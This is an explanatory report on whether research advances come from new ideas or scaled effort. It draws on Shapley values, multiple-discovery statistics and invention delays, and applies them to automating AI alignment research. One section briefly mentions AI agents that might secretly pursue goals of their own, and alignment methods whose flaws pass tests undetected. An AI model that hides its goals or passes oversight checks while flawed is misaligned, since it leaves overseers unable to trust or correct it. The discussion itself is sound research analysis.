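# Attributing research advances to ideas or to scaled effort

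## What does it mean to credit an advance to an idea or to effort?

Some research advances seem to come from a new idea, and others from applying more people, money or computing to ideas that a field already had. Historians and economists of science have long tried to tell the two apart, mostly to understand how discovery happens or to decide what to fund. The distinction has a more immediate use in AI alignment, which *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) describes as the challenge of getting AI systems to behave in the ways people prefer. The problem remains unsolved for systems far more capable than people, and AI developers hope to hand much of the remaining research to AI systems. Whether that would help depends partly on whether a lack of new ideas or a lack of effort has been holding the research back.

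In this report, an *advance* is a result that changed what a field knows or can do, with stated start and end dates. An *idea* is the information a competent researcher would have to be told in order to reproduce the advance. *Scaled effort* is more labour, money, data or computing applied to known ideas, and includes testing many candidates.

The idea behind the electric light bulb is to run a current through a thin filament in an airless glass bulb, so that the filament glows without burning away. The effort went into testing one material after another to find a filament that lasts. Even here the line between idea and effort is a bit blurry. A newcomer would have to be told which material worked, so the testing produced part of the idea. The split also depends on the starting date. Nearly everything is testing if we start counting when inventors already knew that a hot filament glows, but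 the idea's role grows if we start a century earlier, because the glowing filament is then part of the advance.

### Necessary, scarce, or worth having more of

People who argue about whether the idea or the effort deserves credit for an advance are often answering different questions, so they can all be right. In the case of the light bulb, one person might mean that it could not have existed without the idea. Another might mean that plenty of people had the idea, but hardly anyone had a laboratory able to test hundreds of materials. A third might mean that another month of testing would have improved the bulb more than another month of thinking.

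Necessity is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) count something as a cause of a case of disease if, with other conditions fixed, the disease would not have occurred without it, or would have occurred only later. They give the example of a light switch, which people call the cause of the light coming on, although the light also needs power, good wiring and a working bulb. The switch gets the credit because it is the last part to act and usually the only one anybody has to touch. People can make the same mistake about research. The idea looks like the cause if the computers were already there when somebody had it, but the money does if the idea had sat in a journal for ten years before anyone could afford to try it. Both were necessary in both cases, so necessity cannot be used to divide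 the credit between them.

Whether an input was scarce depends on its surroundings. Rothman and Greenland retell the case of yellow shanks, a trait that some strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the trait comes from diet. The biology is the same on both farms, but each farmer credits the factor that varies. Similarly, when every laboratory in a field has the computing and only one has the idea, the idea gets the credit. A decade later, when the idea is in every textbook and computing is scarce, an advance made from the same two ingredients may be credited to spending on computing.

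How much a little more of an input would add is a separate question from whether the input was necessary or used to be scarce. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, considers a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own nothing but their labour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one peasant can bring in a crop worth 9 and that a second peasant adds nothing to it. Labour is necessary, because there is no crop without it, but a wage equal to what the second peasant adds would be zero, and hiring a third would be a waste. A funder with one more salary to spend needs to know how much the extra labour would add, and so does anyone planning to add a million automated researchers to a field.

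### Why the shares can exceed the whole

Saying that an advance was 60% idea and 40% effort often makes no sense. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explains why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 paper reprinted in 2006. When two bricklayers build a wall together, we can fairly judge how much each contributed by counting his bricks. But if one of them only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick tells us nothing about who built more of the wall. Lewontin claims that we can determine how much each cause contributed to an event only if the causes act independently, not if they interact.

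Rothman and Greenland illustrate the problem with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. People who neither smoke nor drink have 1 case per 100,000 person-years, people who only drink have 3, people who only smoke have 4, and people who do both have 12. Drinking triples the rate and smoking quadruples it, so the two effects multiply. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol, and the two shares add up to 142%.

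The arithmetic is correct. Of the 12 cases, 1 would have happened anyway, 3 need only the smoking, 2 need only the alcohol, and 6 need both, so those 6 are counted under both causes. More interacting causes create more overlaps, and Rothman and Greenland point out that the sum has no upper limit. They also describe a dispute in which this was overlooked. In the 1970s scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left over. Whether or not the original figure was right, the reply was fallacious, because the same case can have several causes. "Computing explains 80% of the progress, so ideas explain at most 20%" is the same argument, unless the speaker has first adopted a rule that forces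 the shares to sum to 100%.

Taking logarithms partly solves this problem. When causes purely multiply, the logarithms of their effects add, so in the cancer example smoking accounts for 56% of the logarithm of the twelvefold increase and alcohol for 44%. Economists rely on this when they divide a field's growth between ideas and inputs. But the 56% does not mean that smoking caused 56% of the cases, and the division is exact only if the effects multiply exactly, which they may not.

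### A worked example

Suppose a field's best system scores 10 on a test. The table gives the score with a new idea, with a large increase in effort, and with both.

| | Old level of effort | Scaled effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the idea** | 10 | 30 |
| **With the idea** | 20 | 100 |

The idea alone doubles the score from 10 to 20, and the effort alone triples it to 30. If these effects multiplied, the two together would give 60. They give 100, so each multiplies the score by more when combined with the other.

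The obvious measure of an input's credit is its *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, but these impacts can add up to more than the total gain. Together, the idea and the effort raise the score from 10 to 100. Without the idea the score would be 30, so the idea gets 70 points of credit. Without the effort it would be 20, so the effort gets 80. That makes 150 points of credit for a gain of 90. Counting only what each input adds by itself gives too little credit, with 10 points for the idea, 20 for the effort and 60 unassigned.

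Shapley's rule, now called the Shapley value, averages over the orders in which the inputs could have arrived. If the idea comes first, it adds 10 and the effort then adds 80. If the effort comes first, it adds 20 and the idea then adds 70. The idea's average is (10 + 70) / 2 = 40 and the effort's is (80 + 20) / 2 = 50, which sum to 90 as they should. For any number of inputs, the credit of input *i* is

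φᵢ = E[ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ],

where v(S) is the gain that a set of inputs S achieves without the others, Pᵢ is the set of inputs that arrived before *i*, and E is the average over all orders, each equally likely. With two inputs, this amounts to giving each what it adds alone and splitting the joint 60 down the middle.

The argument for the rule is that it is the only one that meets four standard conditions, which Sergiu Hart (1990) lists in *Advances in Value Theory*. The credits must sum to the total gain, inputs that play identical roles must get identical credit, an input that never adds anything must get no credit, and an input's credit in two combined games must equal the sum of its credits in each. Anyone who accepts all four conditions has to accept the credits of 40 and 50.

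But nothing about the advance requires anyone to accept these conditions. The equal split of the 60 comes from the condition on identical roles, and Hart notes that theorists have studied "weighted" values which drop it. A judge who thinks ideas deserve two thirds of any joint gain would award 50 to the idea and 40 to the effort, which also sum to 90. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics likewise records that several authors have changed the conditions and obtained modified values. Averaging over orders suits a player who wonders what joining a game will be worth, which is how Shapley and Hart both present the value. But an advance that has already happened had one history. If the idea came first, the gains were 10 and then 80, and the other order never happened.

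The credit an idea receives also depends on how the inputs are listed and how the score is measured. Suppose the "effort" in the table consists of labour and computing, each useless without the other. If they are listed separately, the scores stay the same, but there are now three inputs to put in order and the rule gives 30 to each, so the idea's credit drops from 40 to 30. Measuring the score on a logarithmic scale has a smaller effect, lowering the idea's share from 44% to 41% in the two-input version.

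The rule also mixes how necessary a contribution is with how scarce it is. In another of Shapley's examples, traders hold single gloves and a matched pair is worth a dollar. With one left glove and one right glove, each owner gets 50 cents. If a third trader joins with a second right glove, the owner of the left glove gets 67 cents and the owners of the right gloves get 17 cents each, although every pair still needs one of each. That may be a fair way to divide a dollar, but it is an odd description of what caused the pair, because the shares depend on a spare glove that isn't part of it.

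A less ambitious option is to leave the joint part undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* takes roughly this approach in epidemiology, assigning weights to whole combinations of causes instead of single exposures, so that the weights sum to exactly 100%. For the table above, this approach would credit 10 points to the idea alone, 20 to the effort alone, and 60 to having both. The result is less quotable than "44% idea", but it keeps the information that a planner needs, which is that the same amount of effort adds 20 points in a field that lacks the idea and 80 points in a field that has it.

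### What alignment research is short of

Research is *labour-limited* if it would speed up roughly in proportion to added researcher time, and *insight-limited* if more effort would barely speed it up until someone finds a missing idea. Automated labour should speed up alignment research a great deal if that research is labour-limited, but may not if it is insight-limited, unless the AI systems can also supply the idea.

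Whether advances come from ideas or from effort matters a good deal for plans to automate alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a current version of such plans. Developers build AI agents that can do empirical work, such as running experiments and designing evaluations, and check that these agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own. Each generation of agents then helps gather the evidence that the next is safe, and people hand over more of the research at each step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, wants the world to try extremely hard to use AI labour on the problem, which makes sense only if extra labour produces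 a fair amount of progress. Carlsmith does not assume that it will, and the *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* treats doing *enough* automated research as a separate question from doing it safely.

The argument that researcher time is the constraint starts from the view that alignment is engineering. Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, holds that alignment is an attempt to make something rather than to understand something that already exists. Spaceflight was hard, Drexler writes, and engineers solved it without any special insight. Computing went from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics in much the same way, as engineers improved and combined many components. If alignment is like that, it requires building and testing many parts, and more researchers would finish the work sooner.

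Drexler was replying to the researcher Richard Ngo (2022), who argued in *Intuitions about solving hard problems* that hard scientific problems usually do need compelling insights. Ngo's test is whether the people behind a breakthrough can state its key insight so that listeners readily agree it would be a big one *if true*. Einstein's equivalence of gravity and acceleration passes this test. Ngo acknowledges that some cases fit badly, such as Turing machines, which might have looked like a complicated mess before Turing did anything with them. He then reviews the insights behind the main alignment proposals of the time and finds none sufficient for the hard version of the problem. One proposal, for example, is to break complex tasks into pieces that people can supervise. Ngo objects that people already do this whenever they evaluate anything, so the hard part is working out *how* to break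 the tasks up, and he sees little progress on that.

Ngo also explains why trying lots of things should fail in alignment research when it works so well in the rest of machine learning, and this part of his argument bears most on automation. He thinks that, by default, the optimisation that pushes a system towards general intelligence also pushes it towards misalignment. A researcher who explores without a guiding insight is therefore more likely to find a proposal whose flaw is no longer visible than a real exception. The filament search worked because a bad filament burned out in front of the person testing it. If bad alignment methods can pass their tests, testing ten thousand methods will mostly find more bad ones that pass.

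Ngo allows that careful scaling of existing methods might produce aligned systems that solve the rest of the problem. When a commenter suggested that ordinary engineering work could make the insights easier to find, he agreed and said he would add the point. So his disagreement with Drexler is narrower than it first looks, and concerns whether the tests available to engineers are good enough for trial and error to work.

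Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, has a different reason to doubt that more people would help. In his experience, alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time. Each new person able to lead research sets off in a new direction, and support staff and like-minded colleagues might double that person's speed but not much more. In his toy model, every direction would succeed after 30 years of study, so adding researchers who pursue new directions would not bring the date forward. He grants that real paths differ in length, so more people help somewhat. As a hypothetical example, if paths take anywhere from 10 to 50 years with equal probability, one researcher needs 30 years on average. The quickest of four who start together needs 18 on average, compared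 with seven and a half if their work stacked perfectly.

Soares tried to get researchers to stack and failed, which is some evidence, though it comes from one person's acquaintance with a small field. It is also stronger evidence against the value of having many automated researchers than against the value of having fast ones. A thousand AI agents on a thousand separate paths would run into his problem, but an agent that got through 30 years of study in one year would not, provided it could follow the path at all.

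There is little direct testimony about what researchers lack. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) describes a workshop on how people and AI systems work together, where participants most often named a lack of theory as the barrier to progress. That supports the view that ideas limit progress, though only in one subfield. But participants also complained that they had trouble grounding their research in real settings and lacked shared tools for evaluation, and labour and money can address both problems.

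Both sides may also be overlooking a third kind of limit. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that the main obstacles are structural barriers rather than a shortage of intelligence. It disputes the belief that more capable AI will automatically make alignment research more productive, which has led some forecasters to conclude that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, alignment resembles the cornfield with its second peasant, where extra labour adds nothing until something else changes.

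Bowkis and colleagues identify a candidate for that role, the ability to judge results. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Work on making AI more capable is mostly crisp, because researchers can train a model, measure it against a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment has more fuzzy tasks, because nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to find out whether it misbehaves, so researchers measure stand-ins and argue about what these imply. Experiments with automated researchers have so far succeeded on tasks with usable measures, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that such results may not extend to open-ended work. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose new research paradigms, which would ease a shortage of ideas, but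 people would still have to work out which ones were good.

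## Would someone else have made the discovery soon afterwards?

The most direct way to judge someone's counterfactual impact is to imagine history without them. Joseph Swan in Britain and Alexander Lodygin in Russia also have claims to have invented the light bulb, so it would probably have arrived at about the same time without Thomas Edison. His impact on whether it existed was therefore small, however hard he worked on it.

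To judge this, a historian imagines the discoverer absent, looks at who else was working on the problem and how far each had got, and estimates how much later the discovery would have come. Historians can easily forget to ask what the replacement would have needed. In Edison's place, Swan would have needed the same idea and much the same testing of filaments.

The answer depends on how we define the advance and when we imagine its discoverer removed. Edison looks harder to replace if the advance is a complete lighting system that people could buy, because most of his rivals had solved only parts of that problem. David Hilbert reached the equations of general relativity within days of Albert Einstein in November 1915, so losing Einstein that autumn would have set physics back very little. But Hilbert was building on Einstein's own work, including the equivalence of gravity and acceleration,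 which Einstein proposed in 1907, so removing Einstein in 1906 would also have removed the work Hilbert relied on. Alignment researchers similarly dispute how soon others would have developed learning from human feedback.

### The case for inevitability

The usual evidence that discoverers are replaceable is *multiple discovery*, in which two or more people find the same result independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases. They collected them from "histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics" and several other fields (quoted in *The physicists philosophy of physics*, 2024). They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who makes it.

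*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person would make them independently, and that those made only once are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death. Other scientists made them again, so Cavendish's exceptional mind cannot have been necessary for them.

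Lists like these show only that several people *can* have the same idea, the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, because nobody compiling them surveyed all the discoveries that had one discoverer. It is also unclear what should count as the same discovery, and according to INSEAD Knowledge, critics harshly criticized the 1922 list for its vagueness on this point. The discoverers are also not always as independent as they seem. *The physicists philosophy of physics* describes half-formed ideas spreading as gossip, through casual remarks whose meaning nobody notices until they reach someone ready to use them. A rival who got the hint from the discoverer might not have made the discovery if the discoverer had been absent.

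Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know which scientists made a discovery, but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton therefore warns funders against treating duplicated research as waste. If a funder gives only one grant per problem, the discovery might not be made at all.

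### What chance would produce

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied that luck could produce the pattern in Merton's lists. Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery. The number who succeed then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* discoverers is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!,

where λ is the average number. The table shows what happens when λ is 1, so that each possible discovery has one discoverer on average.

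| Independent discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | none |
| 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 13% |

Every discovery in this model is equally easy, and only luck determines how many people make it. People miss 37% of the discoveries, and 58% of those they do make have a single discoverer. A historian who saw only the finished record might mistake the lone discoverers for geniuses and assume that the discoveries with several discoverers were inevitable.

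Historians can't count the discoveries nobody made, and the lists leave out those made by only one person, but the relative numbers of the rest are enough to estimate λ, the average number of times a potential discovery is made independently. If λ is 1, discoveries made twice should outnumber those made three times by three to one, and those made three times should outnumber those made four times by four to one. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, Simonton reports that a Poisson distribution predicts almost all of the variation in both Merton's list and the 1922 list. In a larger study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the times and then genius. Simonton puts the probability that nobody makes a given discovery at over one third, which he thinks counts against inevitability as much as against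 genius.

One objection is that researchers tend to stop once they hear that someone has beaten them, so their chances of making the discovery are not independent. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a model that allowed for this. Simonton replied that the correction was tiny in all three main datasets and was in the opposite direction from the one their theory required.

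A more serious challenge is that the curve may be wrong. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts in four datasets, including Merton's and Simonton's. In one dataset, they counted influential papers as multiples if each displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that the index behind this method can swing from its maximum to its minimum just because one of two papers reporting the same discovery cites the other, so it is least reliable for simultaneous discoveries. But the hand-compiled lists show the same excess, so the finding doesn't depend on the index.

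Li and colleagues conclude that Merton was right about inevitability and wrong only about the mathematics. Alternatively, discoveries may differ in how many people are able to make them, in which case some could be nearly certain and others very unlikely.

The fact that a discovery had only one discoverer is weak evidence that the idea was rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all possible discoveries are easy and have two discoverers on average, while the other half are hard and average 0.2. Easy discoveries would then make up 83% of the discoveries that somebody makes. They would still make up 62% of those with a lone discoverer, because nobody makes most of the hard ones.

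The same arithmetic quantifies Merton's warning to funders. If a discovery has three independent discoverers on average, the chance that everyone misses it is only 5%. If a funder cuts the number of equally able teams by two thirds, the average drops to one and the chance of missing it rises to 37%, so a discovery can look inevitable because many people were trying to make it.

### Counting the rivals

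Researchers who are beaten to a discovery usually leave little trace of their work, but structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, are an exception. They deposit finished structures in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until publication, so its records show when two teams were independently completing the same work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to compare the winners and losers of such races, of which Kellogg Insight (2025) counts more than 1,600 between 1999 and 2017. The scooped teams received 21% fewer citations, but an earlier draft by Hill and Stein (2023) found them only 2.6% less likely to publish. In these cases, a replacement for the winning team's work already existed and was usually published.

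Such races are uncommon, however. Clancy reports that in an earlier version of the study, only 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. In a 1966 survey, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics about being scooped. Although 63% said it had happened to them at least once, only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Assuming that the average project was half finished, Clancy doubles this to get a risk of about 2.5% per project, which is close to the figure for proteins.

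Clancy then uses these rates to roughly estimate the delay. If a researcher abandons a project and there is a 3% chance each year that someone else publishes the result, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, and the average wait is about 33 years. At 10% a year, those figures fall to 12% and 10 years. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which is doubtful, since it may rise as a field learns more or fall as researchers move on.

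The answer also depends on the discovery. Hill and Stein found that proteins likely to attract many citations drew more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the most important discoveries probably have plenty of other potential discoverers, provided that people can see their importance in advance. Discoveries that looked unpromising but turned out to matter are less likely to be made by someone else, because few people are trying to make them.

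The Cold War offers a rough check, since American and Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know the answer. He then learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet Clancy finds little sign that Soviet results transformed American mathematics as a whole when they arrived. Perhaps the most important ideas had already reached the United States, or perhaps mathematicians in both countries had found them.

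Researchers also use multiple discoveries to study how a discovery's surroundings affect its impact. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) describes an automated way to find them, which Clancy explains looks for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together inside the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. This number can't be used to estimate how common multiple discovery is, because the method misses papers with few citations and papers whose citing articles are not available in full. But if two papers contain the same idea, much as human twins share genes, differences in what happens to them afterwards probably come from their surroundings. *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, by Bikard and Marx, used this approach to show that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries made far from centres of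 commercial research in the same field. Someone else might therefore have had the same idea and still had less impact.

### Discoveries that nobody else was close to making

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that people who want their research to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He could find no list of these, although long lists of multiple discoveries exist, so he asked for suggestions. He suspects that many celebrated scientists were only "leading the parade", slightly ahead of others who were going the same way without them.

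Wentworth illustrates the difference with two breakthroughs from the late 1940s at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor, but Wentworth thinks they had little counterfactual impact. They and their colleague William Shockley worried that researchers elsewhere, notably at Purdue University, would build one first. Shockley was unhappy at being left out of the invention, and within months he came up with a quite different transistor. I find the worry about Purdue more convincing evidence of this than Shockley's design, since Shockley was reacting to the first transistor and might not have produced the second without it.

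 The Purdue researchers, by contrast, would have carried on regardless.

Wentworth's other case is Claude Shannon's information theory. Communications engineers in the early twentieth century believed that different kinds of signal needed different hardware. Shannon showed that a channel has a capacity which any kind of signal can use about equally well, and Wentworth knows of nobody else who was close to this result. Discoverers often lack rivals by luck, so the lack of a known rival is only weak evidence that nobody else would have made the discovery soon afterwards. The evidence is stronger when the experts of the time believed something incompatible with the answer, because they were unlikely to be about to find it.

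One problem with this kind of search is that there seems to be only one case in which we can be sure a discovery was far ahead of its time, which is when it had little impact. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists neglected them until 1900, when three botanists reported the same laws within months of one another. We are confident that Mendel was far ahead of everyone else because his work was neglected for so long. But he also made little difference, since the botanists would apparently have started genetics in 1900 without him. If biologists had accepted the laws at once, potential rivals would have stopped looking, and we would not know how close they were.

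This is mostly right about Mendel, although his impact was larger if any of the three botanists relied on his paper to interpret their own results. However, the 34-year gap before the rediscovery is a poor measure of how difficult his idea was. If the chance of rediscovery had been a steady 3% a year, the chance of two more people succeeding within a year of the first would have been about 1 in 2,000. Something had evidently changed by 1900, either what biologists knew or how many of them were interested in the question.

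The dilemma does not always hold, because a discovery can stay hidden for years and still prove important. When the mathematician Évariste Galois died in 1832, he left work that became a foundation of group theory, the study of symmetry in algebra. Most of it was not published until 1846, and nobody had matched it by then, so his rivals were not close. The work still changed mathematics when it came out. Whenever a discovery stays hidden for a while, historians can check whether anyone else matched it, and economists have looked for similar evidence in fields that suddenly lost scientists. Even when a discovery became famous immediately, as Shannon's did, letters and notebooks may show what potential rivals were working on when they heard the news.

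### What the replacement would have needed

Even if Bardeen and Brattain were replaceable, the transistor may still have come from an idea rather than from effort. The researchers at Purdue would have needed an idea too, either the same one or one closer to Shockley's. The presence of rivals shows only that the idea didn't have to come from Bardeen and Brattain.

A person can also be hard to replace without having had a rare insight. Charles Goodyear spent years trying to make rubber durable, mixing it with one substance after another, before he found that heating it with sulphur worked. One person who answered Wentworth nominated Goodyear, arguing that nobody else was looking in that direction. If that is true, Goodyear had a large counterfactual impact, but mostly through persistence.

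Merton's account of genius makes the distinction even harder to draw. He thought that other scientists would eventually rediscover whatever a genius had found, but that it would take a considerable number of them. If so, enough effort can replace an exceptional mind, and a discovery that came from one person's insight might otherwise have come from a large research programme. We can't work out how large by counting the discoverers, because historians seldom know how many other people tried and failed. Three people who found the same result may have been the only three who tried, which would suggest that the idea came easily to anyone who looked, or they may have been the lucky three out of three hundred.

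## What does the delay before a discovery show?

Historians can often work out when a discovery became possible and when somebody made it, even if they can't count the people who tried. The time between the two is the *discovery lag*. If a discovery was cheap and had been possible for centuries, a shortage of money or labour can hardly have delayed it, so people probably lacked the idea. If it came as soon as a necessary component became affordable, people were probably waiting for that component.

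This reasoning only works if we measure the right delay, and the history of general anaesthesia includes several. Chemists could make ether by the 1540s. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy suggested in print that breathing nitrous oxide might relieve pain during surgery, but surgeons took little notice. The dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated surgery under ether in 1846, and surgeons in Europe were using it within months.

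| Delay | Anaesthesia | What people probably lacked if the delay was long |
|---|---|---|
| From feasibility to idea | 1540s to 1800 | The idea |
| From idea to demonstration | 1800 to 1846 | Effort, such as money or testing |
| From demonstration to wide use | A few months | Effort to improve and produce it, or customers |
| From publication to recognition | 1800 to 1846 | Attention to an idea that already existed |

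The idea of using anaesthetics in surgery was in print for 46 years before Morton's demonstration in 1846. Someone who counted the delay from the 1540s would wrongly attribute all three centuries of surgery without anaesthetics to a missing idea. The table is only a rough guide. A long delay between idea and demonstration usually suggests that the work was expensive, but Morton needed little more than ether and a willing patient.

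### Inventions that seem late

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls inventions that could have come much earlier "ideas behind their time". In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), he discusses a survey in which the writer Brian Potter used the AI system Claude to estimate how early many inventions could have appeared. Most could not have come much earlier. The aeroplane, for example, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines became available around 1880 and made flight feasible by the late 1880s, only about 15 years before the Wright brothers flew. Tabarrok's examples of very late inventions are the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

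René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 from a rolled-up sheet of paper, so doctors had not been waiting for a component. They may have lacked a theory of disease that would have made the device useful. Laennec worked out what the sounds in a patient's chest meant by comparing them with what he found at autopsy. A doctor who blamed illness on an imbalance of humours would have had little use for a clearer sound.

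The bicycle is a more disputed case. According to Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of technology, inventors had been designing human-powered vehicles since the 1400s, but they kept to four-wheeled carriages, which were probably too heavy to be practical. In 1817 the German baron Karl von Drais built a two-wheeled wooden machine that riders pushed along with their feet. Crawford thinks the key insight was to imitate a horse instead of a carriage. The earlier attempts are better evidence of a missing idea than a long delay alone, because they show that people were working on the problem but pursuing the wrong design.

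The next seventy years look more like a mixture, because each step took some ingenuity but also cheap, precise metalworking and durable rubber. By the 1860s French makers were attaching pedals directly to the front wheel, so the only way to go faster was to make the wheel bigger, which led to the penny-farthing. John Starley produced the first commercially successful bicycle with a chain in 1885, and John Dunlop introduced inflatable tyres in 1888. IEEE Spectrum also points to a lack of suitable hard roads for Drais's machine. Crawford doubts that roads were the main obstacle, since they improved only after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists asked for better ones.

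Crawford had assumed that Drais used only ancient materials until the computer scientist Nick Szabo pointed out that the machine reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology. In *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, an essay on his blog The Roots of Progress, Crawford says that anyone who thinks an invention could have come much earlier has to rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the obstacle. It is unclear how much the bearings mattered, since carts had rolled on plain greased axles for thousands of years. Someone could test this fairly cheaply by building Drais's machine without ball bearings and trying to ride it.

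Crawford eventually stopped finding it surprising that the bicycle took so long to invent. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, he measures the delay only from when an invention is both technically possible and worth paying for. After that, he expects the wait to depend on the amount of research, the quality of communication, the size of the market and whether there is a taboo. He could not immediately think of a delay that this model failed to explain. One reader replied that the model could explain any delay and did not seem falsifiable. That objection is fair until somebody quantifies the factors. Materials and manufacturing also explain the seventy years after Drais better than the centuries before him.

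It is harder to find a missing component for John Kay's flying shuttle, a device that carries thread across a loom. Kay added only some wood and string in 1733, after people had been weaving for some 5,000 years. Cloth was England's main industry, so there should have been plenty of demand, although weavers who feared for their jobs drove Kay out of the country. But few of the millions of people who wove may have been looking for a better way to do it. The historian Anton Howes, whom Crawford quotes, thinks people often fail to innovate because it never occurs to them.

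### Waiting for the last component

Crawford thinks the best evidence that an invention had to wait is that people badly wanted it, several of them tried and fell short, and a new component then made up the shortfall. His example in The Roots of Progress is ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945. Its vacuum tubes made it over 2,000 times faster at multiplication than a well-known predecessor that used magnetic relays. But the vacuum tube amplifier dates from 1907, so the wait for vacuum tubes can't explain why the computer took another 38 years. Engineers may have needed more reliable tubes or, as Crawford allows, only a key insight.

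Arguments from timing also favour whichever input arrived last. Edge's 2016 essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* reviews the timing of famous AI advances and suggests that many were delayed by a lack of good datasets rather than of new algorithms. Good datasets may well have been scarce, but an advance that needed both a dataset and an algorithm would have closely followed the dataset if the dataset came second. Researchers may also build a dataset because they have an algorithm that they expect to do well on it.

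A sudden jump in progress might still be a sign of a new idea. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, looked for jumps in 38 measures of technology, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend to calculate how many years of ordinary progress the record represented. If a speed record had been rising by 1 mph a year and suddenly rose by 50 mph, the jump would represent about 50 years of progress.

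AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, in 20 of the 38 measures it studied. Ten events caused jumps that were worth more than a century of progress and clearly broke with the earlier trend, and another 53 caused smaller or less certain ones. AI Impacts chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

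Few of the ten biggest events are clear cases of a new idea. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liners. But Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been gradually getting faster for 16 years, which didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, seems to have been built mainly because its designer thought it would be good, and its owners never filled its holds. Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics, but also on a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

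High-temperature superconductors are a better candidate. Physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until researchers tried an unexpected kind of ceramic in 1986. A year later, a similar material superconducted above 90 kelvin. Even here, the larger temperature increase came from the second material, after researchers already knew what kind of material to test.

Grace leaves open whether insights cause more jumps than steady work on known methods does. An important idea may also cause no jump. AlexNet, the neural network that helped convince researchers of the value of deep learning in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth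 rate was rising, as the data on warships suggest.

### How many people were looking

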